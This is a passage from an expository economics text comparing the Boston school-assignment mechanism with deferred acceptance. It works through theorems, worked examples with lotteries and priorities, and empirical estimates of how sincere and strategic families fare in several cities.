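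The reason is that the best equilibrium is the assignment DA would produce from true rankings if the schools used the augmented priorities. Suppose that running DA with those priorities makes some sophisticated students lose the schools they would get under the official ones, and consider the first student to lose hers. Her school must have received an application from a rival who outranks her and would never have applied there under the official priorities. The rival does not rank the school first, since she would then have applied under either set of priorities. She must therefore be sophisticated, because only sophisticated students can be in the top class without ranking the school first. But the rival applied only because she had already lost the school she would get under the official priorities, which contradicts the assumption that no sophisticated student had lost hers earlier.

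The restriction to the best equilibrium matters because sophisticated students can do worse in another equilibrium of Boston than under DA. In one example, there are two sophisticated students and two schools with one seat each. Each student prefers a different school, but has higher priority at the one the other prefers. DA gives both their first choice. Under Boston, they may both play safe and rank first the school where they have priority, so both get their second choice. This is also an equilibrium, because a student who switches to her favourite loses it to the other, who has ranked it first and has higher priority there.

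Pathak and Sönmez checked how often this kind of trap might occur in Boston, using lists that families submitted for kindergarten and sixth grade in the first two years of DA. They randomly chose some students to be sincere, computed the best and worst equilibria, and counted the students whose school differed between the two. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of four shares of sincere students, from 20 to 80 per cent. The largest average count was 0.38 students, in a sixth grade of more than 3,200 with 20 per cent sincere. With 80 per cent sincere, the average never exceeded 0.01.

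There are so few because living near a school or having a sibling there raises a child's priority and also makes the family want the school, so two Boston families will seldom each have priority at the school the other wants. Equilibria differ even less when more students are sincere, because a sincere student gets the same school in every equilibrium (Proposition 2). Proposition 3's restriction to the best equilibrium therefore matters little for Boston, provided that families reach an equilibrium at all.

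Proposition 4 compares the best equilibria before and after a sincere student becomes sophisticated. She does at least as well as before, and no student who was already sophisticated does better. In the small market, if student 3 learns to strategise, she moves up from c to b and student 2 drops from b to c. Pathak and Sönmez conclude that a group like the West Zone parents had no reason to educate outsiders, and suggest that its purpose may have been to let sophisticated families coordinate. The e-mails about which families would rank which school first fit that account. The group's openness to anyone is harder to explain, because by Proposition 4 a new member could never help the existing ones and might take a seat from one of them.

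### Do sincere students always lose?

They do not, and Pathak and Sönmez give an example in which all three students are sincere and each school has one seat. I call the students 4, 5 and 6.

| Student | True ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | d, e, f | d | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | d, e, f | e | 5, 4, 6 |
| 6 | e, d, f | f | 4, 5, 6 |

Under Boston, student 4 gets d and student 6 gets e in round 1. Student 5 has higher priority at e than student 6 but applies there only in round 2, when it is already full, and ends up at f. Under DA, student 5 takes e from student 6, who is then rejected by d and gets f. Student 6 therefore prefers Boston and student 5 prefers DA. Student 6 gains under Boston because the augmented priorities also reorder the sincere students among themselves, in favour of whoever ranks the school higher. She would lose this gain if student 5 became sophisticated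 and ranked e first.

A sincere student can even do better under Boston than under DA without anyone doing worse. Suppose two sincere students each have top priority at the other's favourite school. A third sincere student is rejected by her own first choice and then applies to one of these two schools. Under DA, she may displace the first student, who then applies to the other school and displaces the second. The second student applies to the school that accepted the third and displaces her. The first two students end up at their second choices, and the third must go elsewhere. Under Boston, the third student applies to the same school in round 2, when both schools are already full. The first two students keep their favourites, and she goes to the same school as under DA.

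Like the small market with everyone sincere, these examples show that the sixth premise of the argument for protection cannot hold for every family. Pathak and Sönmez proved that sophisticated students benefit from the Boston mechanism at its best equilibrium, but not that sincere students lose on average or that most of them lose. A district would therefore need data to claim that a switch will get sincere students better schools.

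### What changes when families can choose their district

Pathak and Sönmez study a single district. But some families can move to another district, or enrol their child there with a false address. A 2005 report for Berkeley's school district in California estimated that between 7.8 and 12 per cent of its high-school students lived outside the district. In *Multi-District School Choice*, Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang (2024) let some students choose between two districts, each with its own assignment rule, and find that Propositions 3 and 4 can both fail.

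Their counterexample to Proposition 3 has three students and three schools with one seat each. Two of the schools, North and South, are in the home district, and the third is in a neighboring district.

- A sincere student wants North, then South.
- A sophisticated local student wants South, then North.
- A sophisticated mobile student wants South, then the school next door.

At North, the local student outranks the sincere one. At South, the sincere student comes first, then the mobile student, then the local one.

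If the home district uses Boston, the sincere student asks for North in round 1, so the mobile student gets South by ranking it first. The local student settles for North, and the sincere student gets nothing. If the home district uses DA, the mobile student cannot keep a seat at South. She would displace the local student, who would take North from the sincere student, who would then take South from her. She therefore enrols in the neighboring district, and the other two get their first choices. The local student, who is sophisticated, thus strictly prefers DA.

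Gonczarowski and colleagues concede that such students may be rare. They prove that the expected number of sophisticated students who prefer DA for their own district does not shrink to zero as the market grows, but they do not prove that it grows. Their result against Proposition 4 looks stronger, because it shows that when one district uses DA and the other Boston, a constant fraction of students are sophisticated and would benefit if some particular sincere student became sophisticated. However, the fraction their proof guarantees is below one in a billion billion. They did not try to prove the largest fraction they could, so the true one may be far higher. These results show that the theorems about sophisticated students depend on families staying in one district, but not how often the theorems fail in practice.

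### How bad can equilibrium play be?

In the small market, strategising mostly moves good seats from one student to another. In larger markets it can leave students worse off overall. Ortega applied Ergin and Sönmez's theorem to the large random markets in which about 63 per cent of students get their first choice if everyone lists schools truthfully. When all students are sophisticated, that share falls towards zero in every equilibrium as the market grows. Every equilibrium outcome is stable, so it cannot give more students their first choice than DA does. Under DA, each school receives roughly log *n* applications in a market of *n* students, and a student gets her first choice only if she has the highest priority among all that school's applicants.

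The average placement depends on which equilibrium the students reach. It grows like log *n* in the best one, as it does under DA, and like *n*/log *n* in the worst. With 1,000 students, the average student gets her 7th choice when everyone tells the truth and her 145th in the worst equilibrium. These figures are best read as rough magnitudes, since they match the growth formulas (ln 1,000 is about 6.9, and 1,000/6.9 is about 145).

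Different priorities explain why Ortega finds a fall from 7th to 145th choice, while in the Boston simulations the choice of equilibrium affected less than one student on average. Ortega draws priorities at random, independently of what students want, so students often have priority at schools that others like better. In Boston, children tend to have priority at schools their families want. The fall to 145th therefore shows what the theory allows, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a real city.

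The comparison also changes when there are more students than seats. Ortega cites a theorem by Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno that all stable assignments, including DA's, then give average placements about as poor as the worst equilibrium does here. DA would therefore do no better than the Boston equilibria. Ortega's students are also all strategic, so the result concerns how much strategising harms students in general and doesn't show how unsophisticated families fare.

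### Do families reach an equilibrium?

All these theorems assume that sophisticated families have already found lists that are best replies to one another. In *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism*, Çelebi (2024) asks whether families could find such lists by learning from the previous year. In the model, the district runs the Boston mechanism every year and publishes a cutoff for each school, which is the priority of the weakest student it admitted in round 1. A school that did not fill up in round 1 has a cutoff of zero. In the first year, every family ranks schools truthfully. In later years, each sophisticated family ranks first the school it likes best among those whose previous year's cutoff its child would have met.

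The small market shows how this works when all three students are sophisticated.

| Year | Students 1, 2, 3 rank first | Final assignment of students 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, b, a | c, b, a |
| 2 | a, b, a | a, b, c |
| 3 | a, b, b | a, c, b |
| 4 | a, c, b | a, c, b |

After year 1, student 1 sees that b admitted student 2, who outranks her there, and that a admitted student 3, whom she outranks. She switches to a. Student 3 loses her seat at a and switches to b the next year, which makes student 2 switch to c. DA makes these same moves in four steps within a single run. Çelebi proves that this correspondence is general, so if families start out truthful, repeated Boston reaches the DA assignment after finitely many years. If student 3 is sincere, she keeps applying to a, and the process stops at the year 2 assignment. That assignment is the best equilibrium in Pathak and Sönmez's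 model, and Çelebi proves that this result also holds in general.

This is good support for Proposition 3 because it gives a reason to expect the equilibrium in which sophisticated students do well. In large markets, the result holds approximately even if different children apply each year, as long as they come from the same population. It also assumes that families know their child's exact priority, which is difficult when priority depends on a lottery.

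The outcome also depends on what families believe at the start. In one of Çelebi's examples, DA would give all three students their first choice, but one student wrongly believes at first that she cannot get into her favourite school. She applies elsewhere and displaces another student, who applies elsewhere the following year, and the cycle never ends. Every year one student gets her first choice, one her second and one her last. Cycles can also arise when families are unevenly optimistic, thinking some schools much easier to get into than they are and others harder. If all schools use the same priority order, families' applications always settle down, whatever their initial beliefs.

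Zhang (2021), in *Level-k reasoning in school choice*, does not assume equilibrium. In a level-k model, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Some respond to naive opponents, others respond to those who do, and so on. With strict priorities, Zhang finds that Boston is no less efficient than DA. If families reason this way, Ergin and Sönmez's conclusion that no family would lose by switching from Boston to DA no longer holds, but the complaint that some families understand the game better than others still applies.

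Field evidence suggests that many families do not play equilibrium strategies. Çelebi cites research by Yinghua He on Beijing, where parents played safe too often, and a study of Chinese college admissions by Song, Tomoeda and Xia, in which truthful and overcautious students were each a large share of the population. Pathak and Sönmez's theorems do not cover overcautious families, who are not sincere, because they submit false lists, and not sophisticated, because those lists give up schools their children could have got. A strategy-proof rule would still spare them this mistake if they trusted it enough to tell the truth.

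## Can sincere students do better under the manipulable rule?

Pathak and Sönmez's results depend on strict priorities. When a lottery breaks ties after families submit their lists, a family that ranks schools strategically chooses between uncertain outcomes, and the seats it decides not to try for may go to children whose parents ranked schools truthfully.

### What a lottery does to the comparison

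Che and colleagues describe the two usual ways of running the lottery under DA. Single tie-breaking gives each child one lottery number that counts at every school, while multiple tie-breaking gives her a separate number for each school. DA is strategy-proof either way, because no child can do better by submitting a list other than her true ranking, whatever numbers are drawn.

However, the lottery can block a swap to which nobody has a serious objection. In the small market, students 1 and 3 wanted to exchange schools after DA, but student 2 outranked student 1 at school b. If that rank came from a lottery number, DA would still not carry out the exchange, even though it would violate no official priority. Aytek Erdil and Haluk Ergin (2008) designed a procedure that finds such exchanges after DA has run, but a district that used it would give up strategy-proofness. Che and colleagues set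 out the proof that no strategy-proof rule can help some students, compared with DA and a lottery, without hurting others.

DA with a lottery also ignores how strongly families feel. When two tied children want the same seat, the one with the better lottery number gets it, even if the other wants it far more. At the Boston hearing of 8 June 2005, a parent who had tried to study the new procedure complained that the random number had "preference over your choices". Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, argue that the complaint had merit. The problem is greatest where families want the same schools, as many did in Boston. In 2007–08, with DA in place, only 8 of 26 schools were overdemanded at ninth grade, compared with about 22 if students had picked their first choices at random.

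### Three students who agree on the ranking

Suppose three students apply to three schools with one seat each, and no school gives anyone priority. The students all rank the schools in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer one school to another.

| Student | Value of top school | Value of middle school | Value of bottom school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
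| 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The numbers show which gambles a student would accept. Student 7 would give up a certain place at the middle-ranked school for a gamble between the top and bottom schools if her chance of the top school were better than one in four. Student 9 would need a chance better than two in three.

Under DA, all three tell the truth, and the lottery gives each of them an equal chance at each school. Students 7 and 8 can each expect (0.8 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and student 9 can expect (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

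Suppose that under Boston, students 7 and 8 tell the truth and student 9 ranks the middle school first. She is its only applicant in round 1, so she gets a seat, which is worth 0.4 to her. The other two draw lots for the top school. The loser finds the middle school full in round 2 and ends up at the bottom school. Each of them has a one-half chance of receiving 0.8, so their expected payoff is also 0.4.

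No student can gain by changing her list. If student 9 asked for the top school first, she would be back in a three-way lottery worth 1/3. If student 7 ranked the middle school first, her expected payoff would be 0.1, because she would have a 1/2 chance of beating student 9 to a school worth 0.2, and if she lost, student 8 would already have the top school. The same goes for student 8, and any student who asked for the bottom school first would get a school worth 0. Students 7 and 8 do best by ranking schools truthfully whatever the others submit, so this is the only equilibrium.

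All three students therefore prefer Boston, including two who may be sincere. In effect, student 9 trades her one-third chances at the top and bottom schools for the other two students' chances at the middle school, which they value little. Students 7 and 8 benefit from her false list, because they would each have got 1/3 if she had told the truth too.

This does not contradict Ergin and Sönmez's theorem that no student gains from Boston when everybody is sophisticated, because that theorem assumes strict priorities. If the district published the lottery numbers before families filled in their forms, student 9 would know whether she could win the top school. Boston would then place the students exactly where DA does, and each could expect 1/3 before the draw. The benefit also can't be seen once the lottery is over, when either student 7 or student 8 is in the bottom school. Since the students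 rank the schools alike, every way of filling the three seats is stable and Pareto efficient, so we can distinguish the two rules only by comparing the students' prospects before the draw (ex ante).

### Why the result is general

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that every family does at least as well under Boston as under DA if all students rank the schools alike and no school gives priority. The result holds for any number of schools and students, in any equilibrium where families with the same values for the schools use the same strategy. They assume that each family knows its own values but knows only how values are distributed among the others.

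The proof starts with a family that picks its list by copying another family drawn at random. Its chance at each school is then the average family's chance, which is the number of seats the school fills divided by the number of students. DA's lottery gives every family that same chance. A family can therefore match DA by copying, and in equilibrium its own list must be at least as good as a copied one.

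Miralles (2009), in *School Choice: The Case for the Boston Mechanism*, also found that Boston does better than DA by several ex ante standards when there is only one priority class. Simulations suggested the result holds in more realistic cases. Miralles proposed a modified Boston mechanism that, in the simulations, protected sincere students and kept most of the efficiency.

### What sincere families gain from other people's strategies

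The theorem assumes that every family is sophisticated. To see what happens to sincere families, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues double the example. Each school now has two seats, and there are two students with each set of values, one sincere and one sophisticated. Only the sophisticated student with student 9's values has a reason to lie, and lying guarantees her a seat at the middle school. The other five compete for the two seats at the top school. Each has a 40 per cent chance of getting one, a 20 per cent chance of going to the middle school and a 40 per cent chance of going to the bottom school.

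| Student | Expected value under DA | Expected value under Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Values of 7 or 8, sincere or sophisticated | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Values of 9, sophisticated | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Values of 9, sincere | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Two of the three sincere students gain from Boston. The third loses, because her better chance at the top school doesn't make up for her lower chance at the middle one, which she also likes. Similarly, the general theorem shows that if sophisticated families sometimes misreport, sincere families have a better chance at one or more of the most popular schools under Boston than under DA. A sincere family is sure to be at least as well off overall if a sophisticated family with the same values would also have told the truth.

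Lotteries also make it possible for sophisticated students to benefit when a sincere student learns to strategise, which could never happen under strict priorities. In this example, if the sincere student with student 9's values learns to rank the middle school first, the four truthful students move up from 0.36 to 0.40 and nobody loses. The West Zone Parents Group's willingness to accept new members was puzzling under strict priorities, but it makes more sense if most members' assignments depended partly on the lottery.

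Apesteguia and Ballester (2011), in *Welfare of Naive and Sophisticated Players in School Choice*, asked which rule a sincere family would choose before it knew how much it valued each school. In the six-student example, it would choose Boston, since the three sincere students average 0.347 under Boston and 0.333 under DA. In their model, which has very many students, the top school is worth 1 and the bottom school 0. When the three schools are equally large and the middle one has room for every sophisticated family that ranks it first, sincere families do better on average under Boston if their average value for the middle school is below 0.5. Once they know their own values, those who like the middle school a lot prefer DA, and the rest prefer Boston.

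### When some children have priority

These results assume that schools give no priority to siblings or to children in their walk zones. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues mention some systems without priorities, such as New York's supplementary round and a procedure that Seoul planned for 2010. But most districts have priorities, and Troyan (2012) showed in *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* that even one child's priority can overturn the conclusion.

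In another example with three schools of one seat each, one student has priority at the middle school. She values the top school at 1, the middle at 0.85 and the bottom at 0. The other two students have no priority anywhere and will probably ask for the top school. Under Boston, she must choose between using her priority and trying for the top school, and she does best to play safe and take the middle school, which gives her 0.85. Under DA, she can enter the lottery for the top school and still fall back on her priority at the middle one, so she has a one-third chance of 1 and a two-thirds chance of 0.85, which is worth 0.90 on average.

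Troyan proved that a similar case exists whenever some child can be sure of a seat at one school but not at another, as children in a walk zone often can. Boston is therefore not always at least as good for everyone. It may still be better for children without priority, some of whom can secure the middle school by ranking it first.

Neighborhood priority can also help sincere students under Boston. Families near good schools have to choose between keeping their priority and trying for another school, and either choice leaves openings for children from worse-served areas. In a six-student example by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, the two students who live near the worst school both tell the truth and do slightly better under Boston (0.292 against 0.285). Their general theorem shows only that disadvantaged students have some list that improves their chances at a good school, and a sincere student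 may not submit that list.

Troyan recovered a version of the original result by comparing the rules before students know how much they value each school or what priorities they have. If all students rank the schools alike and all are sophisticated, each expects to do at least as well under the Boston rule as under any strategy-proof rule that treats identical applicants alike. This comparison suits a school board choosing a rule for many years, but it is less suited to judging whether a rule protects a particular group, because it averages over the differences that make some families vulnerable. The theorem also assumes that priorities are unrelated to tastes, whereas families in Boston often want the schools where they have priority.

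### Who gains in a large market

Babaioff and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone ranks the schools alike. In their model, all students have equal priority at every school, and in large markets each student wants only two schools, drawn at random. The students know everyone's preferences and who is sincere, and are uncertain only about the lottery.

In one of their examples, every sincere student prefers Boston and every sophisticated student prefers DA, the reverse of Pathak and Sönmez's result. Two sincere students value a popular school at 4 and want no other. Two sophisticated students also value it at 4 but would accept a second school, which they value at 3. Each school has one seat. Under Boston, both sophisticated students rank the second school first, which gives each an expected value of 1.5 and leaves the popular school to the sincere students, who expect 2 each. Under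 DA, the sophisticated students can try for both schools, so they expect 2.5 each and the sincere students expect 1.

Some students prefer one rule to the other for reasons unrelated to sophistication. Suppose student 10 wants school p and then q, student 11 wants p and then r, and student 12 wants q and then s, and nobody else wants these schools. All three tell the truth under Boston, whether or not they are sincere. Student 12 is certain to get q because student 10 can apply there only in round 2. Under DA, if student 10 loses p, she can still compete with student 12 for q, and she wins half the time. Student 10 therefore prefers DA, and student 12 prefers Boston.

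Random lists keep producing such clusters however large the market grows. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that, for each rule, a constant fraction of sincere students and a constant fraction of sophisticated students prefer it. Their proof guarantees a fraction of about one student in 7,500, but it counts only this pattern, so the true fraction may be much larger. The theorem rules out the claim that either type always gains from either rule, but it does not show which effect is bigger in a given city.

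### A reputation for sincerity

The same paper found that students can sometimes benefit from being sincere if others know that they are. Suppose three students want places at two schools with one seat each, and each student values the better school at 3, the other at 2 and no place at 0. If all three are sophisticated, in the symmetric equilibrium each ranks the better school first with probability 0.8 and has an expected value of 1.67. If one is instead known to be sincere, the other two know that this student will rank the better school first, so they do so with a probability of only 0.6. The sincere student's expected value rises to 1.80, while that of each sophisticated student falls to 1.60.

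She gains only because the others know she is sincere. If they mistook her for a sophisticated student, they would go on as before and she would get 1.67. Families rarely know each other's habits, but they may know something about a neighbourhood or community. Babaioff and colleagues extend the result to groups whose shares of sincere students are common knowledge, although no individual's type is. Some members of a group would then do better if the whole group were sincere and everyone knew it. The extension requires that sincere students not be too common in any group. If first and second choices are worth 4 and 3, sincere students must make up less than three quarters of each group.

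A sincere student may deter some rivals for her first choice, but sincerity can also hurt her if she ranks second a school that is bound to be full, as hundreds of applicants did with the Timilty. In large random markets, a constant fraction of students would do better to be sincere, and another constant fraction would do better to be sophisticated. Babaioff and colleagues think that reacting to demand is usually easier than acquiring a reputation for ignoring it. They conclude that policymakers who care mainly about fairness should still favour DA in most markets.

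### Can a family count on these gains?

Sincere families can't bring about these gains and often won't know whether they exist. Students 7 and 8 get 0.4 only if student 9 likes the middle school enough, guesses that the other two will ask for the top school, and acts on her guess. Such guesses are often wrong. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2018) surveyed families in a system that rewards strategic ranking and found that their beliefs about their chances of admission differed from their actual chances. Mistakes can also help sincere families, since an overcautious neighbour leaves more seats at popular schools, but they can't rely on that either.

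The gain can also disappear when some families can afford private school. Che and colleagues point out that these families can more safely gamble on a popular public school. If student 9 has a private place worth 0.3 to her, she loses less by losing the lottery, and asking for the top school first is worth (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3, or 0.43. She no longer plays safe, and students 7 and 8 are back at 1/3.

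The sincere student with student 9's values is in the worst position. She gets 0.32 under Boston but could have had 0.40 with a better list. Under DA she gets 1/3, and no other list would have given her more. These results weaken the sixth premise of the argument for protection, that unsophisticated families do at least as well under the strategy-proof rule, but not the narrower claim that under DA no child loses a place because her parents submitted the wrong list.

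A school board might reasonably reply that it deals in averages and should not reject a rule that helps most sincere families just because none of them can be certain of the benefit. But the board would need evidence that other families in its own city leave popular schools to sincere applicants, because the theorems assume equilibrium behaviour, and most also assume that families agree about which schools are best.

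### Choice-augmented deferred acceptance

A district might be able to let families show how much they want a school without making it risky to rank schools truthfully. In *Expanding "Choice" in School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2008) designed a three-step rule for this purpose, called choice-augmented deferred acceptance.

1. Each family submits a ranking and also names one target school.
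2. Each school orders its applicants by official priority. Within each priority class, those who named the school as their target come first. The district draws two lottery numbers for each child, and uses one to order the children who named the school and the other to order the rest.
3. The district runs DA with the families' rankings and these orders.

The second lottery number means that a child who has bad luck at her target gets a fresh chance elsewhere.

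In the three-student example, everyone ranks the schools truthfully. Students 7 and 8 name the top school as their target, and student 9 names the middle one. All three apply to the top school first, and it admits either student 7 or student 8. The other two then apply to the middle school, where student 9 has priority because she named it. Each student gets 0.4, as under Boston, but nobody submits a false ranking.

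Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy here because the targets settle the schools' orders before DA begins, and DA is strategy-proof for any fixed orders. A family whose second choice is overdemanded can't harm itself by ranking it second. Official priorities still count in full because targets only break ties. Troyan's student could name the top school as her target and keep her priority at the middle one, which would give her at least 0.90. If priorities are strict, there are no ties to break, and the rule is DA.

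Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with 100 students and five schools of 20 seats each, varying how much the students agreed about the schools. Average welfare was higher under the rule than under DA with either kind of lottery at every level of agreement tested. About as many students got their first choice as under DA with a single lottery, but the students who got it valued it more. The simulations assumed that every student chose the best target given the others' choices.

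Choosing a target is still a strategic decision, although a much smaller one than ordering a whole list. Letting families name more targets would make the decision harder and may not help. In one of the paper's examples, a second target lowers the students' total welfare from 17 to 15.5. Even with one target, sincere students keep some of their old disadvantage. If the six students from the doubled example use this rule and the sincere ones name their favourite school, everyone's chances are the same as under Boston, and the sincere student with student 9's values again gets 0.32. The district could still tell every family to rank schools in true order of preference, but it would have no equally simple advice about which school to name as a target.

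## Who gains and who loses in measured cases?

Babaioff and colleagues proved that in large markets with lotteries, some sincere families prefer Boston and others prefer DA, so a school board cannot predict from theory alone what a switch would do in its own city. Economists have estimated the effect in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Beijing, Barcelona, Amsterdam and New Haven. Their estimates conflict, largely because the studies make different assumptions about what families know.

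### Measuring preferences that families had reason to hide

To compare two rules, a researcher needs to know how much each family values each school. Lists submitted under Boston don't show this directly, so researchers infer it from them.

Researchers first estimate the chance of admission that each possible list offered. Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, did this for Cambridge by drawing 1,000 random samples from the real applicants and working out which applications would have succeeded in each. Researchers then usually assume that each family chose the best list given its beliefs about those chances, and look for preferences that would explain the choice. Finally, they simulate deferred acceptance (DA) with truthful lists and compare the results.

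Estimates of families' gains and losses depend heavily on what the researcher assumes families believed about their chances. In the earlier example, a family can be certain of school a or gamble on a 40 per cent chance at school b, which is worth 100 to it, and get nothing if it loses. If the family plays safe and ranks a first, a researcher who assumes that it knew its chances will infer that a is worth at least 40 to it. But if the family thought it had only a 10 per cent chance at b, its list shows only that a is worth at least 10. If the true value is 20, the family settled for 20 when it could have had 40 on average. The researcher has ruled out this mistake by assumption, and so overestimates the value to the family of the place at a that it got under Boston.

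Researchers often express families' gains and losses as distances, because families generally prefer nearby schools. A gain of one mile means the family is as pleased as if its school had moved a mile closer. This method works only if families did not choose their homes because they were unusually fond of the local school.

A sincere and a sophisticated family with the same preferences and priorities submit the same list under DA, so they have the same prospects. Under Boston, the sophisticated family's list is at least as good as the sincere one's. A switch to DA must therefore be at least as favourable to the sincere family as to the sophisticated one. This follows without any data, but data are needed to determine whether the sincere family gains or loses.

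### When researchers assume that families know their chances

Agarwal and Somaini studied 2,128 children who applied for kindergarten in Cambridge between 2004 and 2008. Families could rank three programmes, and a version of the Boston mechanism assigned the seats. Most schools kept separate seats for children who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches and for those who did not. The second group, the paid-lunch students, faced stiffer competition.

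Cambridge gives children priority at the two schools nearest their homes. Agarwal and Somaini used this rule to test whether families strategised. Families just inside a school's priority boundary should like the school about as much as families just outside it, but those just outside were 5.75 percentage points less likely to rank it first. Among paid-lunch students, the gap was 11 points at competitive schools. The researchers found no gap at a boundary where priority did not change. Some families were clearly trying to use their priority, although this does not show that they strategised well.

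The researchers analysed the same applications under two assumptions. If every list was truthful, the average student would do better under DA, by the equivalent of 0.065 miles. If the lists were instead best replies by families who knew their chances of admission, the average student would do better under Boston, by 0.078 miles.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers interpret lower-ranked choices that a student has little chance of getting. Graham & Parks was the most popular school, and a paid-lunch student had practically no chance there unless she ranked it first. Yet in a typical year, about 60 of some 280 paid-lunch applicants ranked it second. If families never make mistakes, those who waste a place on their list this way must not much want the other schools. Under that assumption, about half the students preferred at most two schools to their options outside the main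 process. DA then has less to offer, since one of its strengths is placing students at their third and fourth choices.

Economists studying Boston's records had counted ranking a full school second as a mistake. A model that assumes families make no mistakes must attribute that choice to their preferences. Agarwal and Somaini could explain 97 per cent of the Cambridge lists as best replies, but this is weak support for the assumption, because almost any list is optimal under some set of preferences.

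Boston's average advantage fell to 0.032 miles, too small to distinguish from zero, under the assumption that families relied on the previous year's chances. It fell to 0.035 miles under the assumption that families did not know how chances varied with priority and lunch status.

The most useful estimate for the argument about protection allows for both sincere and sophisticated families. It assumes that the two groups have the same range of preferences and that sophisticated families know their chances of admission. It puts the share of sincere students at about 36 per cent.

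| Result, by true preferences | DA, all students | Boston, sincere | Boston, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 70.0% | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| Second choice | 13.1% | 6.5% | 12.3% |
| Third choice | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| None of top five | 7.4% | 11.8% | 4.9% |

Sincere students get their first choice slightly more often than sophisticated ones because they always rank it first. About a third of the sophisticated students who like Graham & Parks best rank another school first, which reduces competition for its seats. But sincere students lose out when they miss their first choice, because sophisticated families have often taken the seats at their second.

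The average sincere student does better under Boston by 0.024 miles, and the average sophisticated student by 0.094 miles. The result for sincere students contradicts the sixth premise of the argument for protection, that unsophisticated families do at least as well under the strategy-proof rule, though the difference is only about 40 metres. Among sincere students, 47 per cent do better under Boston, 23 per cent do better under DA, and the rest are indifferent.

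Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, also used a model that allowed families in Barcelona to differ in sophistication. They found that a switch from Boston to DA would leave the average family worse off by the equivalent of €1,020 and would hurt more families than it helped.

We can learn little about Barcelona's sincere families from the average, because there seem to be so few of them. Agarwal and Somaini cite a draft of the study in which over 94 per cent of families were strategic. If the other 6 per cent gained €2,000 each from DA, the strategic families would need to lose only about €1,210 each to produce the same average. The sincere families could also lose more than the strategic ones. Calsamiglia and colleagues estimated preferences and sophistication jointly, so the two groups may want different schools, and the comparison between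 families with the same preferences no longer settles which group loses more.

The discussion-paper version of *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* also estimates that TTC would raise average welfare by €460. TTC is strategy-proof too, so strategy-proofness alone cannot explain the loss under DA. A more likely cause is that DA enforces priorities that families would have gladly traded.

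### Overcautious parents in Beijing

A sincere family's prospects under the Boston mechanism depend on how well other families strategise. Yinghua He's *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* (2015) allows for parents' mistakes instead of assuming that every list was a best reply. According to an earlier version (He, 2012), 914 students competed for places at four middle schools, which used a lottery and gave no priorities. Under these conditions, DA amounts to letting students choose in random order.

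Because the parents in the data were overcautious, anyone who ranked schools truthfully had better chances at the popular ones. If other parents remain overcautious, a switch to DA makes the average sincere parent worse off by the equivalent of an 8 per cent longer distance to school. This loss is also equivalent to exchanging a 13 per cent chance at the best school for the same chance at the second-best. A sincere parent has a 27 per cent chance of being better off after the switch and a 55 per cent chance of being worse off.

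The result changes when He replaces the overcautious parents with sophisticated ones. Sincere parents then gain from DA on average if they make up less than 80 per cent of the population. About 42 per cent of them are still worse off and only 39 per cent better off, so the winners must gain more than the losers lose. Sophisticated parents always lose more from the switch to DA than sincere ones.

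These figures come from the 2017 revision of the paper. In the 2012 version, He reported that truthful parents would gain the equivalent of a 7.1 per cent shorter distance from DA, with 44.2 per cent better off and 35.5 per cent worse off. The revised estimates supersede the old ones, but the change of sign between versions is a reason for caution about both.

### Asking families what they want and expect

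Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking students about their preferences. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (De Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2023) combines school records from Amsterdam with such a survey. According to Kapor and colleagues, students gave each school points, with 100 for their favourite. This let the researchers measure how strongly students preferred one school to another without assuming that they applied optimally.

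Amsterdam then used an adaptive version of the Boston mechanism, in which students who missed their first choice applied again to schools that still had places. This removed the risk of ranking a full school second, but students still had to decide where to apply first. The 2015 version of *The performance of school assignment mechanisms in practice* estimated that about 8 per cent of students applied to a school other than their favourite.

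Some of that caution was unnecessary. *Schoolkeuze Voorgezet Onderwijs in Amsterdam Verslag van een Simulatiestudie* (2014), a Dutch report on Amsterdam's options, mentions pupils who expected a considerable risk of losing the lottery at schools that did not need one. Its simulations covered only pupils recommended for the pre-university track, 65 per cent of whom answered the survey, so the results are a poor guide to how other pupils would fare.

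De Haan and colleagues found that DA gives students higher average welfare than the Boston rule as students actually played it, and attributed this to strategic mistakes. Disadvantaged and lower-ability students would gain most from switching to DA. Amsterdam changed its rule well before the final version of the paper appeared. *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2015) describes how a notary ran DA in June 2015, with a separate lottery for each school.

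Kapor and colleagues interviewed 417 New Haven families about their beliefs and preferences in the summers of 2015 and 2017, after the children had applied to high school. Families could list four schools. The district used the Boston mechanism in 2017. The rule it used in 2015 gave almost the same results for these students.

Of the families that applied, 32 per cent ranked a school other than their favourite first. Nearly half of these families made a mistake, because their chance of admission was lower at the school they ranked first than it would have been at their favourite.

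When the interviewers described possible applications and asked about the chances of admission, families' estimates were wrong by 37 percentage points on average. Families underestimated their chances at first-ranked schools by 12 points and overestimated their chances at second-ranked schools by 30. They hardly seemed to realise that moving a school from first to second place hurt their chances there. Only about one in five correctly answered a three-option question about this, fewer than the one in three expected from random guessing. Even so, only 5 per cent described the process as difficult.

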